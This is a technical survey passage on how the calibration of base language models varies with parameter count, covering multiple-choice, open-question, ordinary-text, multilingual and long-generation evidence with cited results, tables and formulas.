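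Size had a stronger effect when the token to predict was the first token of a name or other entity in Wikipedia text. Both accuracy and calibration improved clearly as the models grew. This result can differ from the one for all tokens, even though both measure next-token prediction, because a small group of tokens has little effect on the overall average. If names make up 5% of tokens and a small model is overconfident on them by 0.30, they add at most 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 to the ECE for all tokens. A small model can therefore look well calibrated on text in general while its confidence in facts is badly wrong.

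On MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, all eight models scored only slightly better than random guessing, but ECE fell with every increase in size. If size made no difference and the eight values were in random order, the chance of this would be 1 in 40,320. The larger models' confidences were lower and spanned a narrower range, so the improvement came almost entirely from lower confidence rather than higher accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their own limits, though lowering confidence on every question would reduce ECE by the same amount.

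Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests on four other model families: OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and FLAN-T5. Calibration improved steadily with size in all of them except LLaMA, where some sizes broke the pattern. They conclude that factors other than size can affect the trend, and that a firmer answer would require models more closely spaced in size.

The checks on these four families add less evidence than their number suggests. FLAN-T5 has had instruction tuning, so it is not a base model. LLaMA-2 has only three public sizes, and three values in random order would be in descending order one time in six. OPT is better evidence, but LLaMA is a counterexample of the same kind. Parameter count seems to predict calibration well within a family whose models share their data and training schedule, as Pythia's do, and less reliably elsewhere.

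### Fine-tuned encoders

Studies of encoders, an older kind of language model, gave mixed results. An encoder such as BERT reads a whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers, which a small classifier uses to choose a label. Most encoders learn to fill in hidden words during pretraining. Researchers then fine-tune them on labelled examples to classify text, so their confidence depends on both stages.

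Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the "base" and "large" versions of five encoders: BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. "Base" here refers only to size: the base versions have 109 to 140 million parameters, and the large versions have 335 to 350 million. They fine-tuned each version on three tasks, with six random seeds, and tested it on new examples from the same source and from a different one. For instance, a classifier trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones also had to judge restaurant reviews.

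On examples from the same source, the large versions had slightly higher ECE in two of the tasks, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They were significantly better calibrated in the third, choosing the most sensible continuation of a sentence. On examples from a different source, the large versions were better calibrated. They were also more accurate on both kinds of test, and Xiao and colleagues recommend the larger version to anyone who has the resources to run it.

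Fine-tuning goes over the same labelled examples several times, so the small disadvantage of larger models in the first two tasks resembles the overfitting in Guo and colleagues' image networks. But repeating a small dataset doesn't fully explain the results, because the task with more data should then have suffered less. Size hurt slightly on the sentence-pair task, which had about 393,000 training examples, and helped on the task that had about 74,000.

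Larger models can also be better calibrated than smaller ones after fine-tuning. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned their four models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly, given only the question. On new trivia questions, the smallest models had higher calibration error than the largest. On arithmetic and programming problems, which this training did not include, calibration was often poor but generally improved with size.

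For base models, the encoder results are mainly of historical interest, because they compare two sizes that differ by a factor of about three and measure confidence only after fine-tuning. They did show, before most of the work on Pythia and its successors, that the 2017 rule about larger networks does not hold for every pretrained model.

### Newer base models

The broadest recent evidence concerns next-token prediction. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested 45 public checkpoints: ten from Pythia, thirteen from Alibaba's Qwen family, and eleven each from DataDecide and Delphi, two sets of open models that researchers built to study pretraining. Instead of computing ECE, they measured how much log loss a simple correction could save. The correction replaces the top token's probability p with

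$$g(p) = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)) and σ is its inverse. With a = 1 and b = 0, nothing changes. A value of a below 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5, and b shifts them all up or down. The other tokens share what is left in their old proportions.

The test used 96 recent web texts, with about 90,000 predictions per model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the correction's parameters, a and b, on half of the texts and scored the correction on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correction did not reduce log loss by as much as 0.34% for any of the 45 checkpoints.

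For a model with a loss of 3 nats per token, a saving of 0.34% is about 0.01 nats. If no more flexible correction of the top token's probability could save more, the calibration error is at most about 0.07, by the bound √(g/2) from the equivalence theorem. This is consistent with the ECE below 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues found for Pythia. The true error may be far below the bound.

Parameter count had a much larger effect on the loss itself. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the curve

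$$L(N) = E + A\,(N/10^9)^{-\eta},$$

where N is the number of parameters and E is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent η ranged from 0.191 for Pythia to 0.313 for Delphi. Ten times as many parameters therefore removed between 36% and 51% of the loss above E. Better calibration could account for very little of this. On ordinary text, then, larger models mostly gain by extracting more information from the context, as the theory in which size improves discrimination would predict.

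A small reduction in loss from this correction doesn't rule out a more complicated pattern of errors. The correction also leaves the relative probabilities of all the lower-ranked tokens unchanged, so the test can't detect errors there. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues partly addressed both problems with small models of their own that predict text one byte at a time. Because a byte has only 256 possible values, they could fit a neural network that adjusts every probability. This still reduced the loss by less than 1% of the estimated loss above E.

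Longer outputs need separate tests, because a model can be calibrated on individual tokens without being calibrated on whole answers. For short sampled answers, Nakkiran and colleagues found no trend in calibration with size in models of up to 70 billion parameters. For long generated text, Cao found that calibration error follows a fairly regular curve as models grow.

The evidence on multiple-choice questions is older. The clearest size comparisons, by Kadavath and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, use models from 2022 and 2023. Nothing suggests that the trend has reversed, but the ECE values for those models are out of date because developers have since changed the data and lengthened the training. A current 7-billion-parameter model answers many of the questions that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia could only guess at.

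*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports ECE for three newer base models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions: 9.5% for Llama-3-8B, 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4% for Gemma-3-12B. The largest model was the best calibrated, but Qwen2.5-7B was better calibrated than the larger Llama-3-8B. Because each model comes from a different family, the differences could come from data or training methods as easily as from size.

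Luo and colleagues also report that ECE falls steadily with size among post-trained models on the same questions, and they say that this agrees with Zhu and colleagues. However, post-training can change calibration by more than the whole difference between these three base models. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 25.1% after both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. If post-training harms calibration less in larger models, ECE will fall with size among post-trained models even where their base models are equally well calibrated. A cleaner test would give the same lettered questions to several base models from one current family, such as the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

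## Are small base models already well calibrated?

Small base models are about as well calibrated as large ones when they answer open questions directly. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in more than 650 evaluations, which covered many post-trained models and 28 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. None of the questions had lettered options.

On ordinary text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found very small calibration errors at every model size, with larger models at most slightly better calibrated. Both results seem to conflict with the multiple-choice studies, where calibration clearly improved with size.

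### Open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues took up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 contain math problems, and those in OpenMathInstruct-2 are mostly competition-level. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and SimpleQA's creators chose questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The five examples in each prompt showed whether to answer with a phrase, a sentence or, for math problems only, a chain of thought.

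Grouping the 50 sampled answers by meaning can change the confidence considerably. Suppose the question is "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Fifteen answers read "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*", nine read "The author was George Eliot", six name Mary Ann Evans, twelve name Jane Austen, and eight name various other people. The most common sentence has a share of only 0.30. Grouping by meaning combines the first three sets, because Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot's real name, and raises the share to 0.60.

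A second model, the post-trained Qwen3-14B, reduces each sentence to its core answer, which gives 24 samples for "George Eliot". It then groups the short answers that mean the same thing. If it puts "Mary Ann Evans", George Eliot's real name, in the same group, the group grows to 30 samples and the semantic confidence is 0.60. Otherwise, the confidence is 0.48. The measured calibration of a base model therefore depends slightly on how well another model groups the answers. This matters less for mathematics, where the answers are numbers or formulas that a program can compare directly.

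Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy and saw no correlation on any of the four collections. Most of the large errors came from post-trained models, which were typically overconfident, and from base models that used chain of thought on mathematics. Three base models from the Qwen3 family show the pattern on OpenMathInstruct-2. The figures are smoothed calibration errors:

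| Base model | Word or phrase | Sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

When the models answered directly, their calibration errors were all about three percentage points or less. Chain of thought raised the error at least sixfold, while more than tripling the number of parameters made no consistent difference.

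Nakkiran and colleagues describe even the models with a billion parameters or fewer as remarkably calibrated. Their evidence comes from three base models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest, is the known exception because its calibration error was high when it answered GSM8K questions in sentences.

A low calibration error on hard questions is also weaker evidence that a small model is well calibrated. A small model knows few of the answers on SimpleQA, so its samples may disagree on most questions and its confidence may rarely rise above 0.3. The average error would then be a poor measure of its calibration on the few answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9. TriviaQA is a better test of calibration at high confidence because it has many questions that even a small model can answer.

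Estimating confidence from samples makes weak models look slightly more overconfident than they are. If a model has 20 equally likely answers to a question, each has a true probability of 0.05. But in 50 samples, the most common answer will make up about 0.11 of the total on average, just by chance. The model then looks overconfident by about six percentage points on that question. This bias should affect small models most, since they are unsure more often, so it can't explain why they look as well calibrated as large ones.

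For other purposes, 50 samples seem to be plenty. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) simulated using fewer samples for models that answer questions about medical images, and found that 10 to 20 were enough for stable calibration estimates.

### Ordinary text

None of the corrections that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried on the 45 public checkpoints reduced log loss by more than 0.34%. The largest reduction from correcting the top token's probability was 0.044%, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

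The larger savings came from corrections that can change the probability of every token. One gives each token its own multiplier and offset, so it can fix a model that always gives "however" too much probability. Another is a small neural network that takes in the model's whole list of probabilities and adjusts all of them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted these corrections on 140 texts and scored them on 48 others, then repeated the process with a different 48. The largest saving, about 0.33%, came from applying the per-token multipliers and offsets to the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

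These savings are only a lower bound on miscalibration. Write q for the model's prediction, c(q) for the actual frequencies of the next token when the model predicts q, and a(q) for the corrected prediction. Then

$$\text{saving} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(c(q)\,\|\,q\big)}_{\text{loss from miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(c(q)\,\|\,a(q)\big)}_{\text{loss that remains}}$$

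where KL is the extra log loss from using one distribution when another is true. It is never negative, so the saving cannot exceed the loss from miscalibration. It can be much smaller if the correction has the wrong shape.

Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at confidences of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and is right 60%, 50%, 80% and 70% of the time, respectively. Every confidence is off by ten points, alternately too low and too high. The two-parameter correction can only shift and stretch the confidences smoothly, so it can remove at most about 0.005 of the 0.024 nats that miscalibration adds to the log loss.

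A correction can also overfit the texts used to set it. The top-token correction raised the largest Delphi model's loss on new text by 0.003%. Miscalibration cannot be negative, so reductions in loss of that size are hard to distinguish from noise.

Measuring ECE directly does not require finding the right correction. Using 15 equal-width bins, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report a top-token ECE of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for the ten Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 points for the thirteen Qwen models. All of these models are well calibrated by ordinary standards.

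The savings show no single trend with model size. The table lists them for the smallest and largest model in each series, as percentages of the original log loss. DataDecide has two series, one trained on C4 and the other on Dolma.

| Series | Sizes compared | Top-token correction | Neural-network correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M and 12B | 0.018, 0.044 | 0.15, 0.08 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 7M and 1.3B | 0.003, 0.007 | 0.23, 0.07 |
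| DataDecide, Dolma | 191M and 1.3B | 0.003, 0.004 | 0.03, 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B and 72B | 0.022, 0.001 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 0.007, 0.003 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Delphi | 447M and 9.7B | 0.014, −0.003 | 0.22, 0.06 |

The top-token saving falls with size in Qwen2.5 and Delphi but rises in Pythia. The neural network saves less on the larger model in three of the six series, which suggests that the smallest models have somewhat more error spread across the whole vocabulary. In Delphi, though, the larger models also trained on more text, from about 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest to 160 billion for the largest, so parameter count may not be the cause. Pythia's models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the decline in the neural network's saving there is better evidence for an effect of size.

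Even there, the effect is tiny compared with the other improvements from size. Pythia's loss falls from about 1.28 bits per byte of text at 14 million parameters to 0.70 at 12 billion. Over the same range, the saving from the neural network falls by only 0.0014 bits per byte, about a quarter of one percent of the improvement in loss. Savings are lower bounds, so calibration could contribute more, but the low ECE values make a large contribution unlikely.

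The clearest sign of a size trend is the fall in ECE in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.33 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion (95% interval for the change, −0.95 to −0.40). Most of this improvement occurs by 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3, ECE falls by only 0.25 points between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the interval for that change includes zero. Larger models may be slightly better calibrated on ordinary text, but even in Qwen2.5 the improvement is less than one percentage point.

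### Why multiple-choice questions show a trend

Nakkiran and colleagues noted the contrast with the multiple-choice studies but did not test what causes it. Several differences between the studies could explain it, though existing results make some of these explanations less likely.

Sampling alone is an unlikely explanation. If a model gives the letter "B" a probability of 0.60, about 60% of its answers sampled at temperature 1 will be "B". Reading the probability and sampling answers therefore give the same confidence, apart from sampling noise, so a lettered question is a case of semantic calibration in which each letter is its own group. The tests on ordinary text also read confidence from single tokens, as the multiple-choice studies did, yet they found small errors at every model size.

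The five examples in every prompt could have hidden a size trend by helping small models more than large ones. However, Zhu and colleagues found a size trend on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, so five examples do not always remove one. They may have a larger effect on open questions, where they show a small model the expected length and form of an answer. Only runs with fewer examples on the same questions could rule this out.

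Using accuracy as a stand-in for scale is a more serious weakness. Nakkiran and colleagues did this because developers rarely publish full training details, but it can hide a trend completely. The Pythia models on MMLU differed in ECE but hardly in accuracy, so they would form a nearly vertical line on such a plot, and readers couldn't see that the highest points belonged to the smallest models. Pooling model families adds to the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, is specialized for mathematics and should be more accurate on it than larger general models, so its position on the accuracy axis would overstate its size.

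Still, substituting a poor measure of scale could have hidden a trend of one or two points, but not bad calibration in small models. If small base models had large errors on open questions, those errors would appear on the plot whatever the horizontal axis.

The format of the questions is a more promising explanation. A model that can't answer a multiple-choice question still has to divide its probability among a few letters, and it may favour one letter whatever the question. Suppose a small model gives "A" a probability of 0.40 on every four-option question, and "A" is right a quarter of the time. Its ECE is 0.15. Without the options, its samples would probably scatter over many answers, and its confidence would fall even if it had no special skill at judging its own knowledge. A model can also favour one answer to open questions, such as the same famous person every time, but its probability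 can spread over many more possible answers.

Pretraining also does little to correct an error that a small model makes only on lettered questions. If such answers make up one token in 100,000, removing the whole error would lower the average loss by a negligible amount. A small network would reduce its loss more by using its limited capacity on common text. A larger network has room to learn rarer patterns, so its calibration could improve on exam questions while its average calibration on text hardly changes. The results for names in Wikipedia text fit this account, since size improved calibration much more for those names than for tokens in general.

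Labeling the options with letters can't be the whole problem, though, because Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration without the letters. Calibration may suffer whenever a task limits the model to a given list of options, or the cause may be the unusual tasks in BIG-bench.

ECE can also fall with size when models habitually state the same high confidence and only their accuracy changes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found this for confidence stated in words. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. As the models grew, their accuracy rose towards that level, so ECE fell. Pythia's trend on MMLU has a different cause, a fall in the model's confidence.

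Most of the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested are newer than those in the multiple-choice comparisons. Perhaps small models used to be worse calibrated on every kind of question, and better data and longer training have since fixed this. The old Pythia models have low ECE on ordinary text, which suggests that they aren't poorly calibrated in general, but they may still be poorly calibrated on questions. Sampling open answers from the eight Pythia models would help to show whether the trend comes from the question format or the age of the models.

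## Where do small models stay badly calibrated?

Small base models stay badly calibrated mainly on tests that score one exact wording of an answer, on questions where the right choice is "none of the above", and in languages with little pretraining text. Adding parameters somewhat improves calibration on the exact-wording tests. But even a model with 52 billion parameters avoided "none of the above", and even models with about 30 billion are more overconfident in other languages than in English.

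### Tests that score the wording

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested four models on question answering. GPT-2 large (0.7 billion parameters) is a base model in the strict sense, trained to predict the next token. BART (0.4 billion) and two sizes of T5 (3 and 11 billion) learned to restore missing or damaged text instead.

Jiang and colleagues tested each model after pretraining and again after fine-tuning on a mixture of question-answering datasets, a method called UnifiedQA. The table gives averages over several multiple-choice tests of science, reading and social common sense.

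| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before fine-tuning | ECE before | Accuracy after fine-tuning | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.4B | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.662 | 0.166 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7B | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.414 | 0.243 |
| T5 | 3B | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.769 | 0.095 |
| T5 | 11B | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.816 | 0.067 |

Before fine-tuning, every model had an ECE above 0.2. Going from 3 to 11 billion parameters lowered T5's ECE by 0.025, while fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model lowered it by 0.136. BART, the smallest of the four, had a slightly lower ECE than the 3-billion T5. On MMLU, which is harder, both sizes of T5 had 27% accuracy before fine-tuning, with ECEs of 0.248 and 0.235. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy to 44% and 48%, but their ECEs were still 0.222 and 0.175.

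These errors are larger than they look, because Jiang and colleagues bin every option instead of only the top answer. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options and is right 27% of the time has a top-answer ECE of 0.73, but binning every option gives 0.365. An ECE of 0.248 is therefore very large on this measure.

Part of the poor calibration comes from how they computed confidence. The prompt showed the options with letters, but they scored each option by its full text, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and then dividing by the total for all the options. If one option has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others together have 1 in a million, the first gets a confidence of 0.99, even though the model assigned almost all its probability to other text.

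The wording of an answer can greatly change the probability a model gives it. In one example, the right answer to a question about a learner driver gets a probability of 0.04 when it reads "devoted" and 0.94 when it reads "dedicated".

Calibration is worse when the model can't see the answer options. For example, a model asked to name the first president of the United States might give a probability of 0.500 to "Washington", 0.399 to "George Washington", 0.001 to "George Washington, the first US president" and 0.060 to "John Adams", which puts 90% of its probability on the right man. If the test compares "George Washington" with "John Adams", the model's confidence in Washington is 0.87, but if the test uses the long version of Washington's name instead, its confidence in Adams is 0.98. A larger model can't predict which wording the test will use either, so size can't remove this error.

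The small base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested had low calibration error even when the prompt listed no answer options, because grouping answers by meaning adds up the probabilities of different wordings, such as the three versions of Washington. Leaving out the options is a problem only when a test scores one particular string.

Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration with the default BIG-bench format than with letter answers. The default format is an intermediate case. The prompt shows the wording of each option, but the model may still begin its answer with "Washington" when the option says "George Washington", and each extra token can lower the option's probability. A letter avoids both problems because it is a single token.

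However, wording probably explains only a small part of the calibration error in Jiang and colleagues' results. General overconfidence was the bigger problem, at least in the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model after further fine-tuning. That model had an ECE of 0.144 on MMLU. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option lowered it to 0.122, while temperature scaling, which only makes all the confidences less extreme, lowered it to 0.075.

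### Rejecting every option

Labelling the answer options with letters does not help with "none of the above", which even the largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested chose too rarely. On MMLU, they replaced option D with this phrase, which made it the right answer to about a quarter of the questions if the correct answers are evenly spread across the four letters. Calibration measured on option D alone became much worse.

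An error in one option's probability causes errors in the others because the probabilities must add up to 1. If "none of the above" is right 25% of the time and the model gives it 5% on average, the other three options together get 20 percentage points too many. A model that gives "none of the above" too little probability is therefore overconfident in wrong answers when that option is correct.

Unfamiliarity with the format is an unlikely explanation. The examples in the prompt came from the same test, so a prompt with 20 of them would typically include about five where "none of the above" was correct, but including them made no difference. Some questions have no single best answer and become ambiguous when "none of the above" is an option, but Kadavath and colleagues judged that the new version made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

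The problem also persists in models newer than those of 2022. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested several model families on questions where "none of the above" was correct. The models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name on the list 34% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues found with their True/False questions that models are much better calibrated when they judge one answer at a time. Half of the proposed answers are right, so a model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can be calibrated by assigning each one a 50% probability. The 52-billion-parameter model was overconfident at the extremes, as answers it rated near 0 were true too often and answers it rated near 1 were false too often.

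So the largest model could often identify a proposed answer as wrong, yet it did not apply this ability to choosing "none of the above". The two tests aren't equally hard, though. The randomly chosen wrong answers in the True/False test might be easy to reject, while choosing "none of the above" requires rejecting three options, including the most plausible one.

### Phrases, sentences and paragraphs

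Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) introduced *LITCAB*, a small add-on layer that corrects a model's confidence. They assembled eight tasks with answers of different lengths to test it, and also ran several uncorrected base models on those tasks. The table averages their ECE figures over three tasks with short phrases as answers, two with sentences and three with longer lists or paragraphs.

| Model | Phrases | Sentences | Paragraphs and lists |
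|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5B | 0.056 | 0.052 | not tested |
| GPT-J, 6B | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.211 |
| LLaMA, 7B | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA, 13B | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
| LLaMA, 30B | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.168 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.162 |

Within the LLaMA family, ECE falls with size on phrases, rises slightly on sentences, and does not improve on paragraphs. The averages overstate the trend on phrases. LLaMA-30B had the lowest ECE of the three models on TriviaQA, at 0.052, but the highest on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at 0.169. Llama 2 improves a little with size in every column, though it has only two sizes here. Liu and colleagues also stored LLaMA-30B's weights at lower precision than those of the other models to fit it on one GPU, which may have changed its probabilities.

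The measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a typical probability per token, and it becomes harder to interpret as answers get longer. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the confidence is 0.9, but the chance of the model writing that exact sentence is only 0.12. Neither number is the probability that the sentence is true. For biographies and encyclopedia-style paragraphs, one post-trained model split the text into separate claims, and another checked each claim against Wikipedia. The confidence in a claim was the geometric mean over the words that expressed it. That mean may largely reflect how predictable the grammar and common phrases are, and there is no reason to expect it to match the share of claims that are correct.

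GPT2-XL, the smallest model, had the lowest average calibration error but could hardly answer the questions. On Natural Questions, only 6% of the more confident half of its answers were right, compared with 47% for LLaMA-30B. Its ECE was still only 0.045 because its confidence was also low.

GPT2-XL's low calibration error is almost no evidence that it can pick out the answers it gets right. Its Brier score was 0.055, which may be no better than the score from assigning zero confidence to every answer. If its less confident answers were no more accurate than its more confident ones, its overall accuracy was between 3% and 6%, and zero confidence throughout would score between 0.03 and 0.06.

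A weak model benefits in this way only if its confidence is low. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found that models of every size tend to report high confidence when they state it in text. The weakest models then have the largest calibration errors.

### Rare facts and arithmetic

Size seems to help with facts in general, since larger Pythia models were better calibrated on names in Wikipedia text. But size may not help when the right answer is obscure and a wrong one is famous. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that, on short factual questions, models tended to be more confident in wrong answers that named well-known people or things than in other wrong answers. The pattern appeared across model sizes and was clearest where the models struggled.

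Fame also explained much of the overconfidence. A correction that accounted for fame lowered confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 and ECE from 0.356 to 0.050, averaged over six models and three datasets.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found a similar pattern when models choose from a list. Accuracy fell from 45% when models chose the least famous names to 3% when they chose the most famous, while confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. The size of that drop depends on how often a famous name is the right answer, but confidence this flat doesn't help identify the mistakes. Neither study is specifically about small base models, so they are better evidence of which calibration problems remain in larger models than of how badly calibrated the smallest models are.

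Mathematics is less of a problem, since the small base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were mostly well calibrated when they answered directly. The questions were mostly word problems and competition problems, though, and results could differ for plain sums, because a model that always fails to carry a digit would give the same wrong answer every time. Few studies have directly tested base models under 3 billion parameters on plain sums.

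### Languages other than English

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on a small base model. The researchers tested the base versions of Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same MMLU questions in 42 languages. The table shows each model's ECE in three of the languages and on average.

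| Base model | English | Bengali | Amharic | Average of 42 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.032 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.023 |

Gemma2-2B, the smallest model, has the highest average calibration error, but Mistral-7B is no better calibrated in Bengali or Amharic. Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Mistral-7B and does much better in Bengali, so training data probably matters more than size here. The largest of these errors is only about seven points. In Amharic, all three models score between 26% and 29% on four-option questions, close to chance, and spread their probability almost evenly over the options.

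On MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options, the order reverses. Gemma2-2B has an average ECE of 0.040, against 0.150 for Mistral-7B and 0.143 for Llama-3.1-8B. But these figures don't show that the small model's top answers were better calibrated. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities on this test have an average entropy of only 0.39 bits, so its top answer must get a probability of at least 0.76 on average. Its accuracy was 19%, so its top-answer ECE would be at least 0.57. The published 0.143 must measure something else, perhaps the error over all options.

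Other comparisons also suggest that training data matters. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 had an average ECE of 23.1% in languages other than English, compared with 4.6% in English. The gap between English and other languages was 5.45 points for Qwen2.5, whose pretraining text covers 29 languages, and 1.56 points for Qwen3, whose text covers 119. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as many tokens, so wider language coverage may not be the only reason for its smaller gap.

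Larger models can be worse calibrated than smaller ones after fine-tuning. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of the encoder XLM-R on English questions and tested them in 12 languages. The larger version was slightly more accurate, but its ECE was 21.6%, compared with 12.4% for the smaller one. Yang and colleagues conclude that calibration improves with size, but these figures contradict that.

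Even in much larger models, confidence can fall less than accuracy when questions are not in English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen3.5 27B on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The models had not yet been trained for the tasks, though they may already have had some general post-training. Outside English, Gemma's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average while its confidence hardly changed. The two Qwen models' confidence fell, but by 2.5 points less than their accuracy.

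In Tamil, Gemma's accuracy fell by 3.9 points, while Qwen3.8's fell by 21.4 and Qwen3.5's by 16.3. Because the models are close in size, Du and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining.

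## Does size prevent drift in long generated text?

Size hardly prevents drift in prose, though it helps moderately with computer code. Large and small base models alike become less and less certain of the next token as they continue a story. Most of the evidence comes from Cao, Gregory Valiant and Percy Liang, who tested 19 base models on generated texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

A story has no right answer, so ECE does not apply to it. Entropy calibration instead compares two averages:

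$$\text{entropy} = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \hat{p}}\,[-\log \hat{p}(Y)], \qquad \text{log loss} = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}[-\log \hat{p}(Y)]$$

Here p̂ is the model, p* is the distribution of human text and Y is a whole text. Both formulas use the model's probabilities, but the first averages over text generated by the model and the second over text written by people. A model is entropy calibrated when the two averages are equal. Dividing them by the number of tokens gives the entropy and loss per token.

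Take a text of one token with two options, where human writers choose the first option 60% of the time:

| Model's probability for the first option | Entropy | Log loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.678 | +0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.696 | −0.085 |

A positive gap means the model is underconfident, and a negative gap means it is overconfident. A probability of 0.50 would also give a gap of zero, so a model can pass this test without having learned anything, just as a constant forecaster can have an ECE of zero. The condition is looser than ordinary calibration because it compares only overall averages, so a model that wrote some texts with too little entropy and others with too much could still pass.

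In Cao's excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles, the model reproduced an article about an episode of *The Office* at 0.07 nats per token. It wrote plausible prose about an Antarctic glacier at around 2.5 nats, "Peruvian Peach, Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups" at 5.0 nats, and scraps of web code at 7.6 nats.

### Why the gap grows with length

In pretraining, the model continues human text, but during generation it has to continue text it wrote itself. Suppose that at each step it gives a total probability of 0.2% to tokens that make no sense in context. It will pick at least one such token in 86% of 1,000-token texts. That token then becomes part of the input. Because the model saw little like it in training, it spreads its next prediction over more tokens, which makes another odd choice more likely.

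Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure this drift, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the loss or entropy per token and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. For generated text, they took the figure at the 700th word.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
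|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM with convolutional inputs | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text but the largest increase on its own text, from 3.17 to 4.11 nats. The models differ in training data and design as well as size, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

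*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many kinds of human-written English text, a model's loss keeps falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why the entropy of generated text rises.

This is consistent with the low calibration error that even small base models have on ordinary next-token prediction. Braverman and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that writes exactly like a person, except that at every token it has a small chance of switching permanently to random tokens. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, a token in human text that deserves a probability of 0.700 gets about 0.699, and the loss rises by only about 0.001 nats per token. No practical measurement of ECE would detect this. Yet by the 1,000th token, the model has switched to random tokens in 63% of its texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000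 tokens, its entropy would have risen from, say, 3 nats to about 8.

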